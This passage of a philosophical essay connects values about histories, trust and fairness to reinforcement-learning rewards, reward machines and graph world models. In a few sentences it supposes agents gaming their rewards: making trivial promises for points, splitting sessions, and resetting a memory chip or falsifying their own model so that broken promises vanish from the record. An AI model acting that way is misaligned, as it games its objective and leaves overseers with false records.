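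Processes such as raining are divisive, meaning that their parts are generally processes of the same kind. Part of some water is likewise water, but part of a cat is not a cat. Alexander Mourelatos compared processes to stuff and events to things in *Events, Processes, and States* (1978), and the linguist Emmon Bach turned the comparison into a formal theory in *The Algebra of Events* (1986). We count eruptions when we say "Vesuvius erupted three times", but we measure an amount of rain when we say "it rained a lot". Bach added that each event consists of some process, much as a ring consists of some gold. Kathleen Gill has questioned whether such facts about verbs show anything about what exists, as others have questioned the inference from mass nouns to stuff.

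The parallel also applies to values. A piano teacher who wants a pupil to practise cares about a process, as does someone who values the flowing of a river. The natural measure of practice is time, which is additive over stretches that don't overlap. An agent that counted practice sessions instead would split one hour into sixty one-minute sessions, which is the same mistake as pouring water into thimbles to get more containers of it. A concert audience cares about an event. It wants to hear the whole sonata, and two performances of the first half are no substitute.

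Kept promises are countable events, but their number is a poor measure of value. An agent that earned a point for each one would make trivial promises, such as promising to blink, just to keep them.

### Rewards that ignore the past

Values about histories have an exact formulation in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. A Markov reward depends only on the current world state $s$ and the agent's action $a$ (and, in some versions, on the next world state). The agent tries to maximise its return

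$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A Markov reward can express some values about a whole history. For example, the total pain over a day is the sum of its intensity at each moment, so a reward of minus the current intensity captures it. The return adds up separate amounts over time, as case (a) does over objects, and it fails in a similar way.

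Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea for Markov rewards with three kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that selects an action in each world state. The second is a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The third is a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of world states and actions. For each kind, Abel and colleagues proved that there is some task in some environment that no Markov reward can express.

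Their example has two world states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action exactly once. If we rename the actions, it becomes a case of keeping one's word. On Monday, Dan tells Clara either that he will come to dinner on Friday or that he won't, and she shops accordingly. On Friday, he comes or stays away. Suppose the world state on Friday is the same whatever he said. Let $y$ and $n$ be the rewards for saying yes and no, and $c$ and $d$ the rewards for coming and staying away.

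| Monday | Friday | Did he keep his word? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| says yes | comes | yes | $y + \gamma c$ |
| says no | stays away | yes | $n + \gamma d$ |
| says yes | stays away | no | $y + \gamma d$ |
| says no | comes | no | $n + \gamma c$ |

The returns of the two histories in which Dan keeps his word add up to $y + n + \gamma(c + d)$, and so do the returns of the other two. Because the sums are equal, no choice of the four rewards can give both good histories a higher return than both bad ones. As with the gloves, the value depends on whether the parts match.

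Abel and colleagues also proved that changing the discount factor or the transitions between world states would not make such tasks expressible. To test how common these tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four world states and three actions, and checked whether some Markov reward made exactly those policies the best ones. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Not every failure matters, since one of their inexpressible tasks concerns only what an agent would do in a world state that it never reaches.

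Later work moved from counterexamples to exact conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats goals as preferences over histories. By the account of Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and one more, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. The extra axiom reflects how returns add up. If a history starts with step $x$ and continues as $h$, its utility is $r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$, so for two continuations $h$ and $h'$

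$$u(xh) - u(xh') = \gamma(x)\,\big[u(h) - u(h')\big]$$

Adding the same step before two continuations can shrink the difference in value between them but cannot reverse it. Dan's word does reverse it, because coming is better than staying away after a yes and worse after a no. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three further classes of task, including tasks that depend on what an agent could have done as well as what it does.

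### A reward machine for a promise

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to write rewards that depend on the past. A reward machine is a small diagram of machine states connected by arrows. It starts in one machine state, and at each step a labelling function identifies which of a fixed set of events have just occurred. These events determine the next machine state and the reward. In one example, a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to a new machine state, and the robot earns the reward for reaching the office only if the machine is in that state.

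A machine for Dan's promise needs four machine states, which are none, pending, kept and broken. It starts in none.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Dan promises to return the bicycle | pending | 0 |
| pending | Dan returns it | kept | 0 |
| pending | Clara releases him from the promise | none | 0 |
| pending | Friday night passes | broken | −1 |

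No other event changes the machine's state. If Dan rides the bicycle back, the machine ends in "kept". If the neighbour brings it back, the machine stays in the same state until Friday night, when it moves to "broken". The two histories now get different rewards, although they end with the same objects. Dan gets nothing extra for keeping his word, so he has no reason to make promises just to keep them.

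The table also contains a disputable theory of promising. If the neighbour took the bicycle from Dan's hallway while Dan was looking for his shoes, the machine would still end in "broken". A designer who finds this unfair has to add another event. The labelling function, which is outside the machine, has to recognise all these events, including the difference between Dan returning the bicycle and the bicycle merely coming back. Recognising them is the hardest part of the problem.

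Reward machines can also express values about the order of events. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an office agent that earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three tasks in the right order. The original reward machines return fixed numbers, so they are a poor fit if the rewards come from people whose ratings vary. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards.

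Reward machines cannot express some other values because they have finitely many states. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can distinguish only histories that regular expressions (a simple language for patterns in sequences) can tell apart, so it cannot count without limit. If Dan can have any number of promises pending at once, the machine would need to know how many he still has to keep. A cap of a hundred would solve the problem in practice, though the count would take 101 machine states. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) addresses objectives that require such unlimited counting. Its rewards apply to a whole trajectory and need not split into rewards for single steps. One of its tasks is to produce some number of steps of one type followed by the same number of another, as when Dan makes $n$ promises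 and then keeps $n$.

A promise without a deadline causes a different problem. If Dan says he will return the bicycle one day, it always remains possible that he will, so only an endless history in which he never does would break his word. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express "whenever Dan promises, he eventually delivers". A reward machine can't, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), because it cannot express conditions on infinite sequences.

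### What the added memory is about

Reward machines suggest a reply to the whole argument, which is that Markov rewards fail because the description of the world leaves something out. The reward for a promise depends only on the pair $(s, u)$, where $s$ is the world state and $u$ is the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an agent can treat these pairs as the states of a larger environment, in which the reward is Markov again and ordinary learning algorithms work. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves a similar result for monitors that measure how well a history satisfies a set of logical formulas. In the dinner example, Friday's world state only needs to include what Dan said on Monday. Abel and colleagues accept that rewards could depend on history, but they take the environment as given and ask what a Markov reward can express in it.

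The reply is right, but it needs some limit. Otherwise an agent could store its entire history in the world state, and every reward would be Markov. If the agent can see one of two things at each step, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 steps. It would rarely meet the same world state twice, so it could learn little from experience.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much memory an agent needs. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical condition, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any further step the two share. The result is the smallest memory that lets the agent evaluate plans step by step, under his assumptions about its preferences. For Dan, a promise made on Monday and one made on Tuesday with the same deadline would merge.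 If a kept promise earns nothing and Dan may promise again, the states "kept" and "none" would also merge, leaving three machine states.

Haskell derives the memory from what the agent cares about, which makes the content of the added variable clear. "Pending" means that Dan made a promise and has neither kept it nor been released from it. This is a record of events, and the bicycle, the shed and Dan's body could all be the same if nothing were pending. A defender of objects who accepts the memory can keep the value but must give up the claim that a list of objects was enough to represent it.

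Valuing an object that records an event, such as a signed contract in Clara's drawer, differs from valuing the event itself. Societies do rely on such objects, and a robot would store its machine state in a physical chip. But a perfect forgery of the contract creates no obligation, and burning the real one doesn't cancel it. An agent that valued the record instead of the event would have a reason to alter the record. If it could reset the chip from "broken" to "none", its own records would show no broken promise.

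### Justice as a value about the past

The best-known political value of this form comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He distinguishes historical principles of justice, on which the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about, from principles on which it depends only on who has what at a given time. In one of his examples, we judge whether it is just that prisoners have so little freedom by asking whether they committed crimes, and a list of what everyone has today doesn't include that information. Taking turns is also a value about histories, although it concerns fair shares.

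In Nozick's theory, a person is entitled to a thing if she acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or received it by a just transfer, such as a gift or a sale, from someone who was entitled to it. Suppose Clara owns a watch and gives it to Dan. In another history, Dan steals it from her. Dan ends up with the watch in both histories, but he is entitled to it only in the first.

An agent need not remember the whole chain of owners, however long it is. A reward machine for the watch needs one state for each person, and its current state indicates the rightful owner. When the rightful owner gives or sells the watch, the machine moves to the new owner's state. When someone steals it, the state stays the same. Dan's possession of the watch is just if the machine is in his state. This works because each step depends only on whether the previous owner was entitled to the watch, though in practice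 somebody must know who the first rightful owner was and detect every theft.

Applying Nozick's principle of rectification, which concerns how to repair past injustices, requires more than a record of events. Nozick admits he has no full account of the principle, but suggests it would use the best estimate of what would have happened without the injustice. If a thief took the watch forty years ago and Dan's grandfather would have sold it the next day, Dan may have no claim to the watch itself, though he might have one to the money. The sale never took place, so no record contains it. To estimate it, an agent needs a causal model that can predict what would have happened if the past had been different.

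## Trust, and whether value belongs to people or to facts about them

Clara lent Dan her bicycle because she trusted him to bring it back. Philosophers usually analyse trust as a three-place relation $T(a, b, x)$, meaning that $a$ trusts $b$ to do $x$. Clara's trust is then $T(\text{Clara}, \text{Dan}, \text{return the bicycle})$. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), fills the third place with something the truster values and leaves in the other person's care, such as a child or a secret. She also distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance. Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular habits to tell the time, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in one day.

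The three-place analysis explains why trust is selective. Ann may trust Ben to feed her cat but not to cut her hair. But people also say simply that Ann trusts Ben, which is harder to express with three places. If it means that she trusts him to do at least one thing, it is too weak, because a burglar may trust his accomplice to keep quiet about the burglary and trust him with nothing else. If it means that she trusts him to do everything, it is too strong, because nobody trusts anyone to do everything.

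Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton (2017), in *Trust as a Two-Place Relation*, argue that plain trust, $T(a, b)$, is the basic kind. On this view, trust is an attitude towards a person, like love or friendship, and Ann trusts Ben with particular things because she trusts Ben. A small child trusts her mother without any idea of the tasks at which her mother might fail. A defender of the three-place view can answer that context fills the third place in "Ann trusts Ben", just as it fills in what Ben is strong enough for in "Ben is strong enough". This answer is more plausible for trust between colleagues than for the child's trust in her mother.

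For a world model, this disagreement affects only how much an entry for trust has to contain. Two-place trust needs a link from Ann to Ben, and three-place trust needs the same link labelled with the task. Only the one-place notion of being a trusting person fits into Ann's own entry on an object list, since she could be trusting before she met Ben.

### Two pairs or a ring

Ann, Ben, Clara and Dan each trust exactly one of the others, and each is trusted by exactly one. They could form two mutual pairs, in which Ann and Ben trust each other and so do Clara and Dan. Or they could form a ring, in which Ann trusts Ben, Ben trusts Clara, Clara trusts Dan and Dan trusts Ann, so everyone trusts somebody who does not trust them back. Suppose each person's age, mood, temperament and other attributes are the same in both worlds.

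Let $t_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ trusts person $j$ and 0 otherwise. The number of mutual pairs is

$$M = \sum_{i<j} t_{ij}\, t_{ji}$$

which is 2 for the pairs and 0 for the ring. Somebody who values mutual trust will prefer the pairs, but the two worlds have the same object list, so this is case (c) of the three-way test.

Adding to each entry how many people that person trusts and how many trust them doesn't help, because all of these numbers are 1 in both worlds. Nine networks fit these numbers, of which three consist of two mutual pairs and six are rings. For an agent that knew only the list and thought all nine equally likely, the expected number of mutual pairs would be two-thirds, whichever network was real.

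A defender of object lists could reply that trust is in the truster's head. Ben has fond memories of Ann in one world and of Clara in the other, so a detailed enough description of his brain would differ between the two. The value would then fall under case (b), since the agent could work out who trusts whom by matching the memories in one entry with the faces in another. This reply works for most people, but it fails if Ann has an identical twin whom Ben has never met. His memories fit both women equally well, yet he trusts only Ann, who differs from her twin in having known him in the past.

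The defender could also treat Ann's trust in Ben as an object with its own entry, which lists the truster, the trusted person and the task, as database designers routinely do. But the entry works only because it refers to other entries. Without those references, the four trust entries would be the same in the pairs as in the ring.

### Supplying the links

A graph-structured world model represents objects as nodes and relations as links, which can have a direction and a type. An agent can calculate $M$ quickly if the model already has a link for each case of trust, but obtaining those links is harder.

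Thomas Kipf, Ethan Fetaya and colleagues showed in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (2018) that a network can find links without labels. Its input is a record of how several objects moved, such as balls that invisible springs connect in some pairs but not in others. Training has four steps:

1. An encoder examines every pair of objects and computes a probability for each type of link between them. One of the types can be "no link".
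2. The method draws a type for each pair at random, using these probabilities.
3. A decoder predicts how each object will move next from its present motion and from messages that pass along the links. Each type of link has its own message network.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the prediction error, with a penalty for straying from prior expectations, for instance that most pairs have no link.

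If the encoder misses a spring, the decoder predicts the two balls it connects badly, so training pushes the encoder to include it. In simulations with five balls, the method recovered the springs almost perfectly. It was less accurate at distinguishing attraction from repulsion among charged particles.

The links in this method represent influence, which is different from trust. A prisoner's movements depend closely on a guard's, though neither may trust the other, and Ann can trust Ben during a year when they never meet. The types of link are also unnamed, so somebody has to work out what each one means.

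Later methods are more flexible. *Dynamic Neural Relational Inference* (Colin Graber and Alexander Schwing, 2020) infers a separate set of links for each moment, which a model of trust would need because people gain and lose trust. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Fan Feng, Phillip Lippe and Sara Magliacane, 2025) learns objects and their interactions from images, then uses them to train agents on simulated robotic tasks. These are still physical interactions. *Social World Models* (Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to trust. Its format records what each character in a story does, observes and thinks, and a recorded thought can connect two people, as when Ann expects Ben to keep her secret.

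A network given the links can still confuse the pairs with the ring. If a standard graph neural network starts all four people with the same vector and updates it with messages from their neighbours, then in both worlds each person receives the same message from one neighbour. The four vectors stay equal after any number of rounds, so any value computed from them is the same for the pairs and the ring. Keyulu Xu and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (2019). The problem disappears if the four people start with different vectors, because after two rounds information from Ann has come back to her in the pairs but has reached Clara in the ring. A designer can also make the network compare the two directions of each link, as the formula for $M$ does.

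### Whether only facts are good in themselves

Once a model contains Ann, Ben and the links between them, a further question is which of these has value. Philosophers who ask this are interested in intrinsic value, the value something has in itself or for its own sake and not because it is useful.

On one view, only states of affairs (facts) have intrinsic value. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that "good" applies only to a thing's or person's having some quality or standing in some relation, not directly to the thing or person. Roderick Chisholm thought that goods such as pleasure and love are best understood as instances of properties, and so as states of affairs like someone's being pleased. Tucker's *States of affairs and our connection with the good* (2024) traces the view that only states of affairs have intrinsic value to G. E. Moore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic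 vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) instead classes Moore as a pluralist about what kinds of things have intrinsic value, because he sometimes attributed it to books and other individual objects.

Tucker argues that the value of Lucy's being pleased is neither the value of Lucy nor the value of pleasure in general. If it were the value of Lucy, she would become less good whenever her mood fell, and a person's value should not change with her moods. It is not the value of pleasure in general because it is better that Lucy and Linus are both pleased than that only Lucy is, even though pleasure itself does not become better when more people feel it. The same reasoning applies to trust. If Ann slowly stops trusting Ben after he moves abroad, something valuable has ended, though neither of them has become less valuable.

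Tucker also argues that an account of value cannot count the value of both people and facts about them. If Linus is good because he is kind, then it must also be good that he is kind, since nobody could sensibly praise him for his kindness and deny that it is a good thing. But if Linus has 10 units of value because he is kind, and the fact that he is kind has another 10, the total of 20 counts his kindness twice, like adding up overlapping quantities of water. Tucker concludes that we must choose between people and facts as the bearers of value, and he chooses facts.

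The argument shows that we should not add the two values, but it doesn't show which one to drop. A ten-pound cheque and the ten pounds in the account behind it do not make twenty pounds, but that doesn't mean the account is empty. Somebody who thinks that the fact gets its value from Linus can accept both values and count only Linus's. Tucker therefore also needs the argument about Lucy's moods, which is strongest for values that change while the person stays the same.

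Tucker argues that restricting value to facts need not demean people, because people matter for their dignity, which, unlike intrinsic value, does not come in amounts. We have reason to produce more intrinsic value, but respecting people does not require us to produce more of them.

He also notes that a person considered together with all her properties is plausibly a conjunction of states of affairs. The dispute therefore matters less to a designer than it first appears, because an entry on an object list, with its attributes filled in, already amounts to a set of facts about one object. An agent can learn that Lucy is pleased from her entry alone, but it cannot learn from a single entry that she loves Linus, or that two people treat each other as equals, because each of these facts involves two people.

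### Abstract states of affairs and concrete facts

Defenders of states of affairs disagree about what these are. Chisholm and many later philosophers take them to be abstract and similar to propositions. On this view, states of affairs exist necessarily, have no place or time, and cause nothing. For example, the state of affairs that everyone is happy exists, but it does not obtain, meaning it is not the case.

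Ross's objection to this view relies on an assumption common among its defenders, that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself. Whether a state of affairs obtains depends on the rest of the world. So if universal happiness would be intrinsically good when it obtained, it must be intrinsically good already, in a world full of misery. This is absurd, since "it is good that everyone is happy" implies that everyone is happy.

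Tucker adds two arguments that do not need that assumption. First, an abstract state of affairs about Ann's friendship with Ben represents the friendship, and it would be strange if the representation were good while the friendship had no value. A painting can be worth more than what it depicts, but only because it adds something, such as style. Second, the state of affairs that everyone is happy can obtain in a world with only one person or in a world with countless people, and the world with countless people is better. The abstract state of affairs is the same in both, so the difference in value must come from what makes it obtain, namely the people and their circumstances.

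He therefore assigns value to concrete facts, each made up of particular people or things and a property they have or a relation they stand in. Lucy's hitting Linus in the back of the car on Tuesday is a concrete fact. It has a time and a place, it can cause other things, and it would not exist if Lucy had not hit him. Lives and relationships are sums of such facts.

Ralph Wedgwood defends abstract states of affairs because people need to compare outcomes that never happen, as when they say it would be better for Chris to live to 85 in good health than to die at 55. An agent that plans has the same need, since it will carry out at most one of the plans it compares. Tucker answers that we can talk about the value an outcome would have if it happened without claiming that it has any value now. A utility function fits this answer, since the number it assigns to a description can measure how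 good the thing described would be. An agent that treated the description itself as the good would have a reason to falsify its own model, just as an agent that values its record of a promise has a reason to alter the record.

Concrete facts also avoid the problem with identifying events by place and time, which made a ball's spinning and its heating up one event. Lucy's being pleased and her being pleased that Linus is in pain may also occur at the same place and time, although the pleasure may be good and the malice bad. Tucker identifies facts by what they contain, so these two facts about Lucy remain separate, provided that the world contains enough different properties. In the same way, Ann's trusting Ben to keep her secret is a different fact from her trusting him to spread a rumour about Clara, even if she trusts him to do both at the same dinner.

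According to Tucker, no concrete fact is negative or general, so none has the form "someone is pleased". Noah Lemos objects that it would still clearly be better for someone to be pleased than for a billion people to suffer. Tucker rephrases this claim in terms of the smallest facts that would make each description true. Any such fact in which a particular person is pleased would be better than any in which a particular billion people suffer. When the comparison is with nobody's being pleased, he says only that the pleasure would have positive value. He accepts that he would paraphrase a comparison with nobody's suffering in the same way, but replies that a paraphrase can be adequate without having the same meaning as the original.

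A graph model has a similar gap, because a missing link is not an item in the model. If Ann has no link to Ben, she may not trust him, or the agent may not yet have found out whether she does. An agent must distinguish these cases to find out whether anyone in a village lacks a person to trust, so its model needs a way to record absence, even if there are no negative facts in the world.

### Love, respect and Princess Diana's dress

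Elizabeth Anderson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). On her account, something has intrinsic value if it is rational to value it whether or not it is rational to value anything else. Ann loves Ben, respects Clara and is fond of her cat, and none of these basic ways of valuing is directed at a fact. Ann also cares about some facts, such as Ben's recovery from an illness, but only because she cares about Ben. Anderson concludes that nearly all the value of facts comes from the people, animals and things in them.

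Anderson also denies that loving someone means wanting him to exist. If he is gravely ill, the best expression of love may be to wish him a quick and merciful death. Respect for humanity does not require people to create more humans either. She concludes that this kind of value does not come in degrees and cannot sensibly be added up. An agent that treated the number of people as a score would misunderstand what it is to value a person.

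In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) make a related case for things. They argue that a thing can have final value, meaning value for its own sake, because of its relations to other things. People who idolise Princess Diana treasure a dress because she owned it, not for its cut or colour. A wilderness may be valuable because humans have never touched it, and it would keep this value even if nobody could ever visit it. An exact copy of the dress, or a forest planted to look wild, would not be valuable in the same way. These values fall under case (c), as does the value of the grandmother's ring.

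Someone who thinks value belongs to facts can say that the valuable thing is the fact that Diana's dress exists. Her ownership then becomes part of the fact, and the fact's value no longer depends on anything outside it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reverses the order of explanation, because the existence of the wilderness is valuable only if the wilderness is. They also find it hard to say which fact is supposed to be valuable. It could be that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist now that it has been made. Or its existence may not be good at all, but its destruction, or only its deliberate destruction, would be bad. The dress is valuable because it belonged to Diana, but they see no reason to think that the fact that it belonged to her is itself valuable.

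Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that people are drawn to the view that value belongs to facts because they assume that to value something is to prefer it or promote it. Preferences seem to concern facts, since somebody who prefers an apple to an orange wants to have or eat the apple. But people also respond to value in other ways, such as protecting a wilderness or cherishing a dress, and neither of these means bringing about as much of something as possible. The two philosophers don't go as far as Anderson, and allow that both facts and things can be valuable for their own sake.

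Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, replies that persons cannot be goals. Someone can aim to speak to Lucy or learn from her, but not to bring her about. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had already conceded that aims are always facts, and claimed only that some things are valuable without getting their value from anything else. Tucker challenges this weaker claim by asking what the value of a dress is for. We rank lives and outcomes to decide what to do, but nobody needs to rank coats and pens. If the value of a dress means only that we ought to treat it with care, then it concerns our duties and not how good the world is.

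He also shows how to handle values that depend on a condition. Suppose a friendship between Linus and Sally is valuable only if it makes them happy. An agent could assign the value to the friendship, subject to this condition, or to the larger fact that Linus and Sally are happy friends. Tucker prefers the larger fact because it contains everything that explains its value. Trust often needs the same treatment. Ann's trust in Ben does her no good if he is a swindler, so the valuable fact may be that she trusts Ben and he deserves it. If two swindlers trust each other and deserve it, the valuable fact must also include what they use their trust for.

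This procedure can never fail, because anything a value turns out to depend on can be included in a larger fact. That makes it useful to a designer, who ends up with a complete account of what the agent has to check. Its success is weak evidence that people value facts, since the procedure would work whatever they valued.

### Valuing a relationship

In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that Ann's reason for loving Ben is her relationship with him, as his friend, wife or sister. For Kolodny, to love Ben is to value both him and the relationship for their own sake, and to see the relationship as the reason for valuing him. If Ann's reasons were instead Ben's wit and kindness, she would have the same reasons to love anyone equally witty and kind, and stronger ones to love someone wittier. She would also have reason to stop loving Ben if he became dull.

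A perfect duplicate of Ben would have all his qualities, but Ann would have no relationship with the duplicate and no reason to love him. A relationship of this kind includes a shared past as well as a present link. If a drug made two strangers trust each other completely, they would trust each other as Ann and Ben do, but without the shared history. The account is less convincing for love at first sight, which starts before there is any relationship to value.

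On Kolodny's view, reasons also differ from person to person. Ann has a reason to value her friendship with Ben that Clara does not have. The number $M$ does not capture this difference, because it counts every mutual pair equally, wherever the pair occurs in the network. An assistant acting for Ann would need to know which node was Ann. If it just maximised $M$, it would let her friendship with Ben lapse to start two friendships between strangers.

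### One concept of intrinsic value or two

Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, thinks that followers of Moore and followers of Kant largely mean different things by "intrinsic value". Followers of Moore want to know how good lives, outcomes and worlds are, so they need a value that comes in degrees, makes the world better when there is more of it, and gives people a reason to promote it. Followers of Kant want to know how to treat people, and perhaps animals and other things, so they need a value that requires respect and that nobody may trade away for something else. Bradley takes their disagreement about whether intrinsic value comes in degrees as a sign that they are discussing different things, just as we would suspect that someone who denied that mass comes in degrees was not talking about mass.

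In Bradley's example, it is much better for a woman called Jane to be extremely happy for ten years than to be mildly happy for ten seconds. If both facts got their value from Jane, it would be hard to explain the difference, because she is equally part of both. She is also equally part of the fact that she is extremely unhappy for ten years, which is bad. Bradley concludes that Jane has the Kantian kind of value and that facts about her happiness have the Moorean kind, which can be positive or negative. Neither gets its value from the other, though her happiness might not matter at all if she did not matter.

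This removes the threat of double counting in Jane's case, because her claim to respect is not an amount that can be added to the value of her happiness. The same point applies to a case that Lemos uses against the value of persons. He imagines a world full of permanently unconscious people and thinks it would not be intrinsically good. Bradley points out that a Kantian can agree and still insist that everyone in it deserves respect.

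The proposal works less well for treasured objects. Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation has intrinsic value because of its history, and that destroying it might make the world itself less valuable. If so, Kagan and the Mooreans are making competing claims about one concept. Bradley replies that the pen may deserve special treatment without adding to the value of the world, but admits that this reply doesn't obviously work. Objects like the pen don't fit the Kantian concept neatly either, because their value seems to come in degrees. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that each of Napoleon's hats may be worth considerably less if many survive. If a hat had value without degrees, as people do on Anderson's view, it would seem to be worth as much as a person. There may therefore be at least three concepts, and Bradley accepts that there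 could be more than two if each has a role in a moral theory that the others don't.

### What each view requires of a model

The views differ in what a model must represent and in what the agent does with it.

| Bearer of value | What the model must contain | What the agent also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Objects with their attributes, links between particular objects, and descriptions of facts that do not obtain | An amount of value for each kind of fact, and a way to avoid counting overlapping facts twice |
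| Persons and treasured things | A lasting entry for each one, with whatever in its history or surroundings makes it matter | The responses that each calls for, such as respect, care or preservation |
| Relationships, as reasons for valuing people | Links with their shared history | A way to identify the person for whom it acts |

No row needs only objects and their own attributes. These would be enough to model valuable facts if every such fact concerned one person at a time, as hedonists believe, because each person's entry would include their pleasure and pain. Persons almost support the object list, because each needs a lasting entry, as the separateness of persons also requires. But the entry must still matter when none of its attributes has any value. A patient who will never regain consciousness contributes no pleasure, knowledge or trust to the world, so an agent that valued only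 facts about these things could delete her entry without loss, while an agent that respected persons could not.

If Bradley is right that there are two concepts, a model needs both the valuable facts and the persons, and the agent needs a rule for when they conflict. Suppose Ann has told Dan something in confidence. If he reveals it, Ann will never trust him again, but the partners in two couples who have suspected each other will learn that they were mistaken and trust each other from then on. Speaking would add one mutually trusting pair overall, but if Dan owes Ann respect, he should keep quiet. An agent who wants more trusting pairs and an agent who respects Ann could have exactly the same graph of who trusts whom, so no improvement in the model would settle what Dan should do. Bradley leaves such conflicts to moral theory, along with the question of whether one of the two concepts is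 more basic.

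## Fairness: values about how things are distributed

Trust involves two people at a time, while fairness can involve everyone who has a claim to something. Suppose Ann, Ben and Clara each have 10 units of some good in one world, and have 2, 10 and 18 units in another. The total is 30 in both, so an agent that adds up holdings, or any fixed multiple of them, is indifferent between the two worlds, though most people would call the first one fairer.

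### Measuring inequality

The Gini index, named after the statistician Corrado Gini, compares every person with every other. For $n$ people with holdings $x_i$ and an average holding of $\mu$, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|$$

In the second world, the three pairs differ by 8, 16 and 8. The double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 64, and the divisor is $2 \times 9 \times 10 = 180$. The index is about 0.36, compared with 0 in the first world.

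The economist Anthony Atkinson's index has a parameter that expresses how much inequality matters. When the parameter is 1, the index compares the geometric mean of the holdings with the ordinary mean:

$$A_1 = 1 - \frac{(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}}{\mu}$$

The cube root of $2 \times 10 \times 18 = 360$ is about 7.11, so the index is about 0.29. On this measure, (2, 10, 18) is as good as a world where everyone has 7.11. Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, call this equal amount the equality equivalent. With a parameter of 0.5 the index falls to 0.14, and with a parameter of 2 it rises to 0.54, because a higher parameter gives more weight to the people with least.

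The two indices can differ on which of two worlds is more unequal. Suppose the holdings are (1, 13, 16), which also add up to 30. The Gini index falls to 0.33, because the gap between the richest and the poorest has narrowed from 16 to 15. The Atkinson index with parameter 1 rises to 0.41, because Ann, who already had the least, has lost half of her holdings. An agent instructed to reduce inequality would need to know which measure its designers meant.

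Both indices depend on the whole list of holdings. An agent can compute the Atkinson index with parameter 1 from three totals: the number of people, the sum of their holdings and the sum of the logarithms of their holdings. The Deep Sets theorem covers functions of this form, which add up quantities for each person and then transform the totals. Inequality therefore seems to fall under case (b) of the three-way test, although some preferences for (10, 10, 10) need less than this.

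### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more, the worse off the person who receives it. Their value is a sum over people,

$$V = \sum_i p(x_i)$$

where $p$ rises with each extra unit, but by less and less. If $p$ is the square root, (10, 10, 10) scores 9.49 and (2, 10, 18) scores 8.82. The sum separates the two worlds without comparing anyone with anyone else, so it falls under case (a).

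In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Derek Parfit stipulates that each unit of well-being is a roughly equal benefit, whether it raises someone from 9 to 10 or from 99 to 100. If the units were pounds, a utilitarian would also use a flattening curve, since an extra pound usually benefits a rich person less than a poor one. A prioritarian applies the curve to well-being itself.

Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy child and one child with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit illustrates such a choice with well-being levels of 20 and 10 in one outcome and 25 and 9 in the other. If the first outcome is the city, adding the square roots of the children's well-being gives a higher total for the suburb (8.00 against 7.63), and so does adding the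 logarithms. A function that gives more priority to the worse off, such as $p(x) = -1/x$, gives a slightly higher total for the city (−0.150 against −0.151). A prioritarian can therefore agree with Nagel that helping the second child is more urgent and still choose the suburb.

The curve also needs a fixed population. Otherwise an agent could raise its score by spreading the same well-being over more people, just as it could by pouring the same water into more glasses. Parfit avoids this problem by comparing only outcomes that involve the same people.

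### Valuing equality itself

Parfit uses "Telic Egalitarian" for someone who thinks it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Suppose a sum $\sum_i v(x_i)$ expressed only this value. The worlds (10, 10, 10) and (5, 5, 5) contain no inequality, so they must get the same score, which means $v(10) = v(5)$. The same argument applies to any two levels, so $v$ is constant, and the sum gives the unequal world (2, 10, 18) the same score as (10, 10, 10).

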